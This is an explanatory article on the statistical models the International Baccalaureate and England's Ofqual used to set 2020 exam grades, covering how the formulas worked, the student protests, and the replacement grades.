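# Tom Simonite's reporting on the 2020 exam-grading algorithms

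## The International Baccalaureate's grading model and Simonite's July 2020 report

In spring 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic closed schools in much of the world, and exam bodies cancelled the exams that normally decide school-leaving grades. Two of them used statistical models to set grades instead: the International Baccalaureate (IB), a Geneva-based foundation that runs an international high-school programme, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Students in both systems protested against the results, and by the end of August both bodies had replaced many of the grades. Tom Simonite, a journalist at the American technology magazine WIRED, reported on the IB's model in July 2020 and on the wider backlash in August.

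Simonite was then a senior writer covering artificial intelligence at WIRED. According to the trade news site Talking Biz News, he had joined the magazine in June 2017 from MIT Technology Review, where he was San Francisco bureau chief, and had earlier written for New Scientist. He later became a senior editor at the magazine and then, Talking Biz News reported, moved to The Washington Post.

### What a final IB grade decides

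Students working towards the IB diploma take six subjects, some at higher level and some at standard level, and receive a grade from 1 to 7 in each. They can earn up to three more points for an extended essay and a course called theory of knowledge, so the highest possible total is 45. *The IB Diploma Programme Provisional Statistical Bulletin, May 2020 Examination Session* (International Baccalaureate, 2020) lists 170,343 candidates at 3,020 schools. About half were entered for the full diploma and the rest for single subjects.

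In a normal year, final exams make up most of a student's grade, as Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out in a criticism of the model. The rest comes from coursework, which the IB calls internal assessment (IA). In the sciences, the IA counts for about a fifth of the grade.

Universities usually choose their students before the exams, using predicted grades. These are the grades teachers expect students to achieve, and schools also send them to the IB. In many countries the resulting offer is conditional, and the student keeps the place only by reaching a stated score. *What Happens When AI is Used to Set Grades?*, a Harvard Business Review article of August 2020, traced the lost places of that summer to this arrangement. A student who needs 38 points and gets 36 may have no university to go to in the autumn. In the United States, good IB grades can also earn college credit, which can reduce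 the cost of a degree.

### What Simonite reported

Simonite's article, "Meet the Secret Algorithm That's Keeping Students Out of College", appeared the same week as the IB's results. This account of his reporting is based on other publications that summarised or cited it.

*The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (Gupta, Ganapini et al., 2020), a digest from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, has the most useful summary of Simonite's report. According to the digest, Simonite found students who lost conditional offers and scholarships when their IB scores came in too low. He also reported that the model had to use information from other schools when a school entered few IB students, and the IB replied that it had built a custom equation for each school. Gizmodo's *Grading Algorithms Are Fucking Over the Futures of International Students* repeated Simonite's finding that scores were far lower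 than teachers had expected, and reported about 15,000 signatures on a protest petition. *IB results day* (2020), an opinion piece in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, cited statements in WIRED and the Financial Times from students and teachers who confirmed the sharp drops.

None of these summaries gives the number of lost places, but other reporting from the same month describes the complaints in more detail. In *IB results 'scandal'*, an explainer for the education magazine Tes, Lough (2020) heard from students who scored more than eight points below what they expected, and from parents whose children had high predictions but received no diploma. According to the petition, scores fell by up to 12 points. In Gulf Times' *Global exam grading algorithm under fire for suspected bias*, Avi Asher-Shapiro of the Thomson Reuters Foundation interviewed Isabel Castaneda, a high-ranking student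 at a public school in Colorado. She failed several courses, including higher-level Spanish, her native language, and expected the lost college credits to cost her thousands of dollars.

By late September the petition had more than 25,000 signatures, a large number for a cohort of 170,000. The count can't be used as an error rate, because parents and teachers could sign too and students who did better than expected had little reason to complain.

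### How the model set a grade

Before the results came out, the IB explained its method in a letter, *IB Assessment for May 2020 examination session during COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). After the complaints began, it explained the method again in *Awarding May 2020 results further information* (2020). The model had three inputs.

Teachers normally mark coursework, called the internal assessment (IA). IB examiners then check a sample from each school and adjust the school's marks if the teacher has been too generous or too harsh. In 2020, examiners marked every piece in most subjects, more than 920,000 in all.

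The IB then used the predicted grade directly in calculating each student's mark, and said it gave the prediction the same weight for every student. In other years, it had used predictions as background, to see how schools thought the new cohort compared with earlier ones.

The third input was what the IB called school context. For each subject in each school, the IB computed a factor from past data and applied it to every student taking that subject at that level. The factor reflected how accurate the school's predictions had been and whether its students tended to do better or worse in exams than in coursework. For schools with no past data in a subject, the IB used a formula based on pooled coursework marks and predicted grades from every school that taught it.

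The IB calculated a mark from these inputs and converted it to a grade from 1 to 7 using grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. It had promised schools and universities that overall outcomes would be similar to those of May 2019 unless there was clear evidence that the cohort had changed, and it set the boundaries with that aim. A committee of IB staff and examiners reviewed the results before release.

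The IB did not disclose the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. They only illustrate how a school factor can lead to different grades for two students with identical records. Suppose that prediction counts for 60 per cent and coursework for 40 per cent, and that a grade 5 begins at 62 marks and a grade 6 at 74.

| | Student at school A | Student at school B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade of 6, converted to a mark out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
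| Coursework mark out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Weighted mark (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70) | 76 | 76 |
| School factor | +3 | −4 |
| Final mark | 79 | 72 |
| Grade | 6 | 5 |

Earlier students at school A had done a little better in their exams than their coursework and predictions suggested, while those at school B had done a little worse. The student at school B therefore loses four marks, even if they are nothing like those earlier students and this year's teacher predicted with perfect accuracy. A classmate with a weighted mark of 80 also loses four marks but still gets a 6. The deduction is the same for the whole class, but it lowers the grade only of students just above a boundary.

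There is some evidence that the real formula had this shape. An IB chemistry teacher and an anonymous collaborator tried to reconstruct it from their own students' results, and the teacher published the work as *How M20 IB grades were calculated* ("M20" is the May 2020 session). They found that a weighted prediction, plus weighted coursework, plus a constant for the school, reproduced every student's mark exactly in the classes they could test. For the teacher's higher-level chemistry class the formula was:

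mark = 0.522 × predicted grade (%) + 0.325 × coursework (%) + 7.2

A student with a predicted grade of 5 (71 per cent of the maximum of 7) and half marks in coursework came out at 61, a grade 4. At the collaborator's school, the constant was about +6.75 in chemistry and −6.56 in physics, so a school could gain in one subject and lose in another.

The IB has not confirmed any of this. The data covered only a handful of subjects, and the teacher warned that other formulas could fit the same marks just as well. Outsiders could not tell from what the IB had published whether coursework or the prediction counted more. Cherwell's writer had assumed that coursework was now the main thing distinguishing students, but the teacher's fit gives the prediction more weight.

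Students could not check their own grades either. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, which lists Simonite's article as a source, reports that the IB declined requests to publish the model and that Norway's data protection authority wrote to ask for details. School leaders had already complained about the lack of transparency on results day. In *IB's grading algorithm is a huge mess* (2020), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil called the process secret and destructive.

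### The IB's defence

The IB first argued that teachers' predictions are unreliable. It said that in a normal session, 55 per cent of students score at least one grade above or below their teacher's prediction. On that view, gaps between predictions and results are ordinary, and the summer of 2020 only made them more visible.

The figure supports the claim that predictions alone would have been a poor substitute for exams, but it does not show that falls of several grades are common. According to the International Baccalaureate's letter, it is an average over 2010 to 2015, so its newest data were already about five years old. It also counts errors in both directions, and the IB did not say how many students normally score below their predictions and how many above.

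A stronger point emerged in August, when the International Baccalaureate's *May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme Results Adjustment FAQ* (2020) reported that teachers had predicted 35.4 per cent more 7s, the top grade, than before, and 17.5 per cent more 6s and 7s combined. A better cohort may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it, because teachers knew that their predictions would not be checked against exam results.

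Outside experts accepted this part of the argument. In *AI is not the enemy here* (Wu, 2020), Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor at the business school INSEAD, said that using predictions alone would most likely have been unfair, because schools inflate them to different degrees. Anton Ovchinnikov of the Smith School of Business in Canada, whose daughter was an IB candidate that year, thought the rise in predicted 7s made some adjustment justifiable. Grace Abuhamad, who had studied bias in credit scoring, made a similar case for taking school context into account. A school that inflates its predictions gains an advantage over honest schools, and a correction based on the school's record can remove it.

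The IB also pointed out that the overall pass rate had risen from 77.83 per cent in 2019 to 79.10 per cent, and the average diploma score from 29.65 points to 29.92. It said that specialists in educational statistics had tested the model and that it had checked the method against five earlier years of results.

### Whether a normal distribution answers the complaints

The totals show that the IB did not mark the whole year down compared with earlier years, contrary to what some students believed. If teachers raise their predictions and overall results stay the same, the average student must fall further short of the prediction than students did before. Much of the disappointment was therefore unavoidable under any model that held results to the 2019 level, and a final grade below the predicted one is not by itself a sign of error.

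But most students were complaining about their own grades, and the totals don't show whether individual grades are right. Suppose one student who would have earned a 7 in the exam receives a 5, while another who would have earned a 5 receives a 7. Both have the wrong grade, but the average and the distribution are unchanged. *160k+ high school students will only graduate if a statistical model allows* (2020), a critique written in June, before the results came out, gives an extreme example. If every student received a random mark and the grade boundaries were then set to reproduce the previous year's distribution, the statistics would look perfect even though the grades were meaningless.

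The IB's model was far better than a lottery, but the thought experiment matters because the IB set its grade boundaries to match the 2019 results. A close match shows that the boundaries worked as intended, but it is very little evidence that the right students received the right grades. A useful test would run the model on students from an earlier year, who did sit their exams, and count how often it gave them the grade they earned. The IB's check against five years of data may have included such a test, but the IB gave no such error rate in its public explanations of the model.

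Only 141 candidates received the full 45 points, compared with between 201 and 278 in each of the four previous years. A perfect score requires a 7 in all six subjects, so one unfavourable school factor is enough to prevent it. This may explain the drop, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

The best evidence of individual error comes from students whose final grade was lower than both their coursework grade and their predicted grade. Ovchinnikov called such results nonsensical. The International Baccalaureate's *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* (2020), which announced the revised grades, included the example of a student with a predicted grade of 5, a coursework grade of 6 and an original final grade of 4. Optimistic predictions by teachers cannot explain this result, because examiners had marked the student's coursework two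 grades above the final grade. A negative school factor could have caused it, as could the way the model converted predictions and coursework into marks.

Small schools faced a further problem, because a factor computed from few students is unreliable, as Gupta and colleagues noted about small classes. If one of a school's four chemistry students in 2019 was ill on exam day and scored three grades below the prediction, that result alone would lower the class's average accuracy by three quarters of a grade. The chemistry teacher's collaborator guessed that the IB added students from earlier years until it had about 30, which would reduce the effect but also mean relying on older cohorts, and perhaps on teachers who had since left.

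### Two disputes about the model

The IB objected to the word "algorithm", which appeared in Simonite's headline. In its July statement, it said that students received their grades through "an IB awarding model, not a computer-based algorithm". Experts who spoke to the Thomson Reuters Foundation disagreed, and they were right on the ordinary meaning of the word, since an algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output. In its letter, the IB also referred to a "calculation" and to a "formula" for schools without data.

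The IB could fairly say that people supplied the inputs, since examiners read the coursework, teachers made the predictions, and no machine judged an essay or a lab report. It could also have objected to the looser label of artificial intelligence, which several commentators used. If the chemistry teacher's reconstruction is right, the core of the model was a sum of three terms that anyone could put in a spreadsheet. But when a student's examiner and teacher both thought the work deserved a 6 and the student received a 5, the formula caused the difference. The argument over the word "algorithm" returned the following year, when a headteacher quoted in Tes' *International Baccalaureate 'algorithm defies logic'* (2021) attacked the IB's use of historical data in its 2021 grading.

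The disagreement over school context is harder to resolve. Critics said the IB had judged students by the record of earlier students at their schools. Joe Lumsden, secondary principal at an international school in Bangalore, worried about bright students at a school that had never done well, and added that nobody outside the IB could tell whether the model had lowered their grades. Others expected low-income and Black students to suffer most, since schools with few resources tend to have weaker records. They based this on how such models often behave and had no breakdown of the 2020 grades.

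In August the IB replied that school context was "not based on previous cohorts' performance" but reflected how predictions, coursework and exam results had related to one another at the school. On that description, the factor should not lower grades at a school where students usually earn 4s and teachers correctly predict 4s. A famous school whose teachers usually predict 7s for students who then earn 6s would get a negative factor. The chemistry teacher's collaborator proposed a version of the formula that works this way, with adjustments based on the gaps between past results, past predictions and past coursework. If that version is correct, the simple charge that the IB marked down weak schools is wrong.

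The IB's reply does not answer the complaint, however, because those gaps came from earlier students. Cherwell's writer gave a good example. At a school where many students hold unconditional offers, often from American universities, some will ease off before the exams and finish below their predictions. The school then looks as if it predicts too generously, and the correction falls on a later student who has a conditional offer and every reason to work hard. The IB's own procedure for reviewing results also suggests that earlier cohorts affected the grades. According to Tes, a school could argue that its 2019 data had not been typical, or that its 2020 cohort was stronger than earlier ones. Neither argument would have had much purpose otherwise.

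## How England's A-level formula set grades in August 2020

Ofqual openly started from earlier students' results, whereas the IB said that its school factor did not reflect them. Ofqual's model covered GCSEs, which students in England take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18, usually in three subjects and often to get into university. A-level grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. Schools and colleges entered about 275,000 students for 718,000 A-level grades in summer 2020. A formula determined most of the grades that the exam boards issued on 13 August.

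### The instruction and what schools supplied

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced on 18 March that the exams would not go ahead. On 31 March he directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages, explains how the regulator carried out the instruction.

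The direction gave Ofqual little room to be lenient. Ofqual accepted that too low a grade harms a student more than too high a grade, and that this was a reason for leniency. It decided against general leniency because inflated grades would lose credibility and disadvantage students from 2019 and 2021 who competed for the same places. It made smaller concessions, such as assuming that every student would have turned up for every exam.

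Schools had to supply two judgements for each student in each subject. The centre assessment grade (CAG), named after the exam boards' word for a school or college, was the grade the school thought the student would most likely have achieved in the exam. The rank order listed the school's students in the subject from strongest to weakest, without ties. Two members of staff had to sign off the judgements, and Ofqual told schools not to disclose them to students or parents.

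### Why Ofqual did not simply use teachers' grades

Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of students more than the grades teachers estimated. A teacher who places every student one grade too high still ranks them correctly. In the research Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates were correct, a third were too high and a sixth too low. But the estimates correlated fairly strongly with actual grades, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.85.

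The CAGs of 2020 were generous too. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent. Holding results to the 2019 level would have meant lowering about 90,000 of the 718,000 entries from A or A* to B or below.

Teachers could have proposed too many high grades without being dishonest. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. Even careful estimates can add up to too many high grades. Suppose ten students each have a 70 per cent chance of an A. An A is the most likely grade for each, so a teacher who follows the instructions proposes ten As, although only about seven of the students would have earned one.

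Ofqual's second argument was that accepting every teacher's grade would have rewarded the more generous schools, a point outside experts had also made in support of the IB's school factor. Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard, and it rejected a uniform national cut because that would have kept the unfairness between schools. It also rejected predicting each student's grade from their own GCSE results, because the correlation with A-level results, 0.57 to 0.71, is too weak to decide an individual's grade. Instead, it used statistics to fix the set of grades available to each school and the teachers' rank order to decide which student got which grade.

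### The formula for larger groups

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model. For each grade in each subject at each school, the exam boards calculated:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Every share in the formula is cumulative, meaning the share of students who get that grade or a better one.

- P is the share that the school's 2020 class will receive.
- c is the share that the school's students achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
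- q is the share predicted for the 2020 class from its GCSE results.
- p is the share predicted in the same way for the classes of the previous three years.
- r is the fraction of students whose GCSE records the exam boards could match. They calculated it for the 2020 class and for the past classes, and used the lower figure.

The predictions came from a national table for each subject, which sorted past students into tenths by their average GCSE grade and showed how each tenth had done at A level. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1 per cent of the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent of the fifth tenth. If the 2020 class had the same GCSE profile as earlier classes, q and p were equal and the class was given the school's past results. The formula adjusted those results up for a stronger class and down for a weaker one.

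The exam boards then assigned grades down the rank order, rounding the number at each grade to whole students. Finally, they gave each student a notional mark based on their position within the grade, and shifted the grade boundaries nationally so that each subject's results came close to its national prediction. This could change the grades of students just above or below a boundary.

The CAGs do not appear in the formula. In a large group, they mattered only because schools ranked students within each proposed grade. If a school had proposed an A* for everyone in such a group and kept the same order, the students' final grades would not have changed.

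### A class of 20

In this invented example, a school entered 60 students in a subject over the previous three years, and none of them failed. This year's 20 students have somewhat weaker GCSE results than their predecessors, and the exam boards can match 90 per cent of them to those results, so r is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past share (c) | Predicted, past classes (p) | Predicted, this class (q) | Result (P) | Students out of 20 | Teachers' proposal |
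|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10% | 8% | 6% | 8.2% | 2 | 3 |
| A | 30% | 27% | 23% | 26.4% | 5 | 7 |
| B | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50.5% | 10 | 12 |
| C | 80% | 75% | 69% | 74.6% | 15 | 17 |
| D | 95% | 91% | 86% | 90.5% | 18 | 19 |
| E | 100% | 98% | 94% | 96.4% | 19 | 20 |

For the A*, the calculation is 10 + 0.9 × (6 − 8), which gives 8.2 per cent. That is 1.64 students out of 20, which rounds to two. The teachers proposed three A*s, so the student ranked third gets an A. That student may be almost as good as the two above, but a rank order doesn't show how far apart students are. The third student can only get an A* if the school ranks one of those two lower.

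The formula gives 96.4 per cent of students an E or better, which leaves 3.6 per cent for a U. In this class of 20, that is 0.72 of a student, which rounds to one. The student ranked last therefore fails, although the teachers proposed an E and nobody at the school had failed in three years. Nine of the 20 students get one grade below their CAG.

This happened to real schools as well. An article in the London Review of Books (2020) cited data from one school where the formula predicted fails even though there had been none in recent years, and noted that even a fraction of a pupil could force a fail. It attributed this to the use of national figures, which penalised schools that did better than average. At the invented school, no past students failed, although 2 per cent of similar students nationally would have, so the school was evidently good at getting weak students through. The formula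 still adds fails at the national rate when a weaker class arrives.

A brilliant student at a school with no past A*s faced a similar obstacle. With Ofqual's example table, one student from the top tenth would add at most 0.36 of an A* to the class's quota, whatever the class size, and the quota had to reach at least 0.5 to round up to one. If the rest of the class resembled previous classes, the student could get an A* only through the final national adjustment.

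### Small groups and private schools

A few unusual students can distort the record of a small group, so Ofqual gave the CAGs more weight there. Many accounts, including the one in the London Review of Books, describe the thresholds as classes of fewer than five students and classes of five to 15. The actual rule was more complicated. Ofqual measured the size of a group by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two numbers:

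H = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ current entry + 0.5 ÷ past entry)

If H was below 5, students received their CAGs. If it was above 15, the exam boards used the formula alone. In between, they mixed the two, with a weight of (15 − H) ÷ 10 on the CAGs. These examples show the effect:

| Students this year | Students in past three years | H | Weight on CAGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 90% |
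| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 0% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |
| 40 | 5 | 8.9 | 61% |

At a school with steady class sizes, the CAGs therefore stopped affecting grades once a class reached ten students, not 15. A large class could still benefit from its CAGs if the school had only recently begun to teach the subject, and a school with no past results in the subject kept all its CAGs.

Because CAGs were generous on average, students in small groups tended to do better. If the top three students in the invented class had been a class of their own, with nine predecessors, all three would have kept their A*s. Private schools have small classes far more often than state schools do, as the London Review of Books pointed out, so the model was less likely to lower their students' grades.

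The rule did not depend on school type, and state schools with small classes also gained from it. Its effect varied widely by subject. Ofqual classed 72 per cent of centres teaching Latin and 69 per cent of those teaching music as having small cohorts, but only 9 per cent of those teaching mathematics. Among students with matched GCSE records, the share of grades at A or above exceeded the statistical prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin, 17.5 in music and 0.4 in mathematics.

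Ofqual had foreseen that small groups would push results up. It could have kept the national totals level by marking larger groups down further, but it refused to penalize their students for other schools' optimism. That was the better choice, although students in large classes still had to compete for university places with students who had kept their teachers' grades. Applying the formula to a class of three would not have worked well either, because its past results are of very little use in predicting how the next three students will do.

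### How Ofqual tested the model

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 candidate models by using data from earlier years to predict the 2019 results, then checking the predictions against the grades students had actually earned. Some models used regression to estimate each student's mark or grade from earlier attainment. The Direct Centre Performance models were among the most accurate. They were also easier for four exam boards to run consistently across up to 157 qualifications, while some of the regression models failed to produce a stable solution.

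The test had a serious gap because teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by the marks they went on to get in the exam. The models were therefore given the correct order, taken from the results they were supposed to predict. The London Review of Books called the test rather weak for this reason, and Ofqual said that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. Teachers make mistakes when they rank students, so the figures are best read as an upper limit for large groups. The Royal Statistical Society (2020), the professional body for statisticians in Britain, warned a week before the results that rankings were especially uncertain for students in the middle of a class, and said that statistical techniques existed to account for this.

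Even with perfect rankings, the chosen model often missed the exact grade. Its accuracy at A level ranged from 27 per cent in the worst subject to 68 per cent in the best, according to the London Review of Books. Ofqual emphasised a more lenient measure, how often the model came within one grade. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model did so for more than 90 per cent of students, after Ofqual excluded centres with fewer than ten entries.

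Accuracy to within one grade is less impressive than it sounds, because A levels have only seven possible results. In 2019, about 68 per cent of A-level grades were an A, B or C, so predicting a B for every student would have been accurate to within one grade that often. The model clearly beat that, but a one-grade error is still serious for a student who needs an A and gets a B.

Ofqual also compared the model with ordinary marking, in which examiners do not always agree. It found that the model matched students' real grades about as often as ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give. The comparison fairly shows that exam grades are uncertain too, but it makes the model look better than it was, because the test used perfect rankings. The model also did not read students' work, as an examiner does.

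A school's past results are also a limited guide to its next class. In *How bad were Ofqual’s grades*, Duong, a parent who had warned of the flaws in advance, called the link weak. Ofqual's own test supports this. Schools' real results in GCSE English language changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups of students. The result also means that a school about to have an unusually good year would probably have received grades closer to its average.

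### The dispute over a confidentiality agreement

Independent statisticians might have pressed these points before the results came out. Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row* reported that the Royal Statistical Society wrote to Ofqual in April about the difficulty of estimating grades and called for an advisory panel with independent members. Ofqual set up a technical group, but Ashby and Witherspoon wrote on the society's behalf to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, that too few of the group's members were independent of government and the exam regulators. The society had offered two of its fellows, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

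The society sent that letter on 14 August, the day after the A-level results, and said the agreement would have stopped the two fellows from commenting on the choice of model for some years. Taylor (2020), the chair of Ofqual, replied that the agreement left members free to comment on the model and barred them only from disclosing confidential information shared within the group, according to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*. He also accused the society of causing "widespread misunderstanding and suspicion". Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reported both this accusation and the society's claim that the agreement would have silenced its experts for five years. Stian Westlake, the society's chief executive, told Tes that Ofqual's defence was "pretty desperate stuff" and that a lawyer had found the agreement very widely drafted.

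Both sides may have been partly right, since an agreement can allow comment on a model and still make useful comment difficult if the reasons for criticising it come from confidential meetings. This was more of a problem because Ofqual (2020) had told head teachers that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results days, so outside experts could not examine the full method until students had their grades. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* reported that the society had obtained a review, in which the statistics regulator would examine whether the developers had followed its code of practice.

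### Whose grades fell

The London Review of Books reported that 39 per cent of final A-level grades were lower than the CAGs. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the CAG, but the remaining 3.6 per cent, about 26,000 grades, differed by two or more. A student could also lose a conditional university place over a drop of one grade, as IB students could.

Across the whole year group, the share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019, after falling by about one point the year before. Ofqual had expected some increase because of the small groups.

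Whether the model was fair to disadvantaged students depends on which comparison is used. Before choosing the model, Ofqual checked its predictions for 2019 across schools with different shares of poorer students, ethnic minorities and girls, and found mostly very small effects. This check could not have revealed the advantage of small private-school classes, because it left out the small-group rule and centre assessment grades. Ofqual later analysed the calculated 2020 grades by student background and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

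That finding means only that gaps between groups stayed similar to those of earlier years. The London Review of Books remarked that the model was fair in that it accurately reproduced existing injustices. Comparing the results with the CAGs can give a different answer. The research Ofqual reviewed suggested that teachers generally overestimate disadvantaged students more than others, though less so among high achievers. If that held in 2020, a return to past patterns would have lowered disadvantaged students' proposed grades more than other students', even if the gaps in final results stayed the same.

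The model's accuracy also differed between schools. In A-level biology, Ofqual found that the model predicted individual grades less accurately at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual said this did not disadvantage those schools, because the errors went in both directions. That is true of a school's average, but more of its students would receive a wrong grade, and those graded too low would not benefit from their classmates' errors.

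National totals hide such errors, as they did in the IB's results. Suppose a student takes three subjects and the model is 68 per cent accurate in each, the best figure from Ofqual's test. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three grades are correct is about 31 per cent. Some of the errors would help the student, but a university offer usually depends on the whole set of grades. Ofqual acknowledged that some students would receive lower grades than they would have earned in an exam. It offered them an autumn exam, which was too late for most university courses starting that year.

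## Protest, replacement grades and Simonite's August 2020 report

Two days before the A-level results, ministers added another safeguard besides the autumn exam, but the plan lasted less than a week. The Scottish government had just given in to protests over its own adjusted grades, and PoliticsHome's *UK Government vows ‘triple lock’ for A-level results* described the English plan as an attempt to avoid a repeat.

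### From mock exams to teachers' grades

The government announced the plan late on 11 August, and the Department for Education's *Triple lock for students ahead of A level and GCSE results* gave details the next day. Students could keep the calculated grade, take an exam in the autumn, or ask their school to appeal for the grade they had received in a "valid" mock exam (a practice exam taken at school). The department left Ofqual to define "valid".

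Teaching unions called the change panicked and chaotic, and universities wanted urgent clarification, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities seek ‘urgent clarification’ on A-level ‘triple lock’* (2020). Ofqual said publicly that it understood the government's reasons and would publish rules early the following week, but it had objected in private. Its chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the regulator had warned Williamson that it could not be confident of producing valid grades this way. His evidence is in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), the transcript of a hearing on 2 September.

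Students received their grades on Thursday 13 August. Within days, hundreds of them gathered outside the Department for Education and chanted "fuck the algorithm", according to a London School of Economics blog post by Daan Kolkman, who researches algorithmic decisions in the public sector. Axios reported in *How an AI grading system ignited a national controversy in the U.K.* that one student whose grades fell had won a prize the year before for a dystopian story about an algorithm that sorts students by class.

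Ofqual published its rules for mock exams at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. By Taylor's account, the department and Williamson's office had agreed to them, and FE Week reported that Williamson later confirmed the government's approval. That evening, however, Williamson telephoned Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, and then Taylor, and asked for the board to reconsider. The board met at about ten o'clock, and Ofqual withdrew the rules the same night. Its *Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020* (2020) said only that the board was reviewing the policy.

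Taylor told MPs that the board now thought the situation was getting out of control. Appeals based on mock exams looked likely to give 85 to 90 per cent of candidates their CAG in effect, while leaving out a small number who could not use them. They would also take time, which put university places at risk. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to give everyone their CAGs.

Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, announced the decision on Monday 17 August and apologised. Each student would receive the higher of the CAG and the calculated grade, and the same would apply to the GCSE results due that week. Williamson said the next day that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Wales and Northern Ireland also dropped their adjusted grades. Meadway (2020), in *‘Fuck the Algorithm’*, a comment piece for the left-wing site Novara Media,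 called this a major victory for the protesters.

Collier resigned on 25 August, days before she was due to face the education committee (ITV News, *Ofqual chief regulator Sally Collier quits role after A-levels exam results fiasco*, 2020). In her resignation letter, she wrote that the lessons concerned both the design of algorithms and "how people feel about them as a fair way of making decisions" (Collier, 2020). Her predecessor, Glenys Stacey, took over until December, and Taylor stayed on as chair.

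Ofqual designed the formula, but Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, summed up its written defence as "Not me, guv". Taylor replied that Ofqual accepted its share of responsibility. He said it had first advised holding socially distanced exams and then delaying them, and that Williamson had cancelled them without consulting it further.

Taylor thought the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept such grades. If many students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, he said, the model has to give about a fifth of them a B, although all of them can reasonably consider themselves A-grade students. This explains much of the anger, since a student who does badly in an exam at least had the chance to do well. But Taylor's argument makes the failure sound more inevitable than it was. The advantage for small classes and the poor accuracy in some subjects were faults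 of this particular model, and students had good reason to object to them too.

### The IB's revised rule

The IB changed its grades on the same Monday. Ovchinnikov explained in Wu's article that IB students could at first ask only for their coursework to be re-marked, and could not challenge the calculation. On 14 July, nine days after the results, the IB also began letting schools send evidence that the results did not match their students' performance. About 700 of the 3,020 schools had done so by the 14 August deadline.

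The International Baccalaureate then adopted a new rule for all students, including those at schools that had not complained. Schools could see the revised grades from 5 a.m. GMT on 17 August, only hours after Ofqual's decision on Sunday evening, so the IB was probably not reacting to that decision.

The rule compares a student's coursework grade with the grade the teacher predicted. If the prediction is no more than one grade below the coursework grade, the coursework grade becomes the final grade. Otherwise, the original result stands. No student's grade could go down. The first three rows below are the IB's examples, and the fourth is invented.

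| | Predicted grade | Coursework grade | Original final grade | Revised final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction above coursework | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Prediction equal to coursework | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction one grade below | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Prediction two grades below | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The last two students produced coursework of the same standard and started with the same final grade. One gains two grades because the teacher predicted a 5, while the other, predicted a 4, gains nothing. David James, deputy head of Bryanston, an independent school in England, called this unfair in Tes' *IB offers new grades to tackle ‘algorithm’ controversy* (2020) and expected more appeals.

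The IB did not explain the cut-off in its announcement. It may have distrusted coursework that was far better than the teacher expected, perhaps because the student could have had help. But the IB's own examiners had marked that coursework, and in the announcement it called the resulting grade a validated data point. The new rule penalised some students for having a strict teacher, although the original model had partly been a correction for generous ones.

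It also did not help students who were counting on the exam. A student with a predicted grade of 7, a coursework grade of 5 and an original result of 5 stayed on a 5. Coursework normally counts for about a fifth of the grade in the sciences, but it could now determine the entire grade.

### What the two remedies cost

The IB could fall back on students' work because it had already collected and marked it for the original model. Ofqual had asked schools only for grades and rankings, so when it dropped the formula, it had only the schools' grades to use.

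Both remedies raised results sharply. The figures below come from the International Baccalaureate's *Final statistical bulletin* (2020) and the earlier provisional bulletin, Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), and a summary by the school leaders' union NAHT.

| | 2019 | 2020, original | 2020, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades at A or above | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| IB diploma pass rate | 77.83% | 79.10% | 85.18% |
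| IB average diploma score | 29.65 | 29.92 | 31.34 |

In England the change added about 75,000 grades at A or above. Whieldon (2020) reported in *Top results at A-level almost double under new system*, for FE Week, that the share of A* grades reached 14.3 per cent, almost double that of 2019. Final results were slightly higher than the grades teachers had proposed (CAGs), because students kept any calculated grade that was higher than their CAG.

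At the IB, the number of students with the full 45 points rose from 141 to 339, well above the total in any of the previous four years. The average subject grade rose from 4.67 to 4.95, equivalent to raising 28 of every 100 grades by one point. Some of that increase may have come from re-marked coursework.

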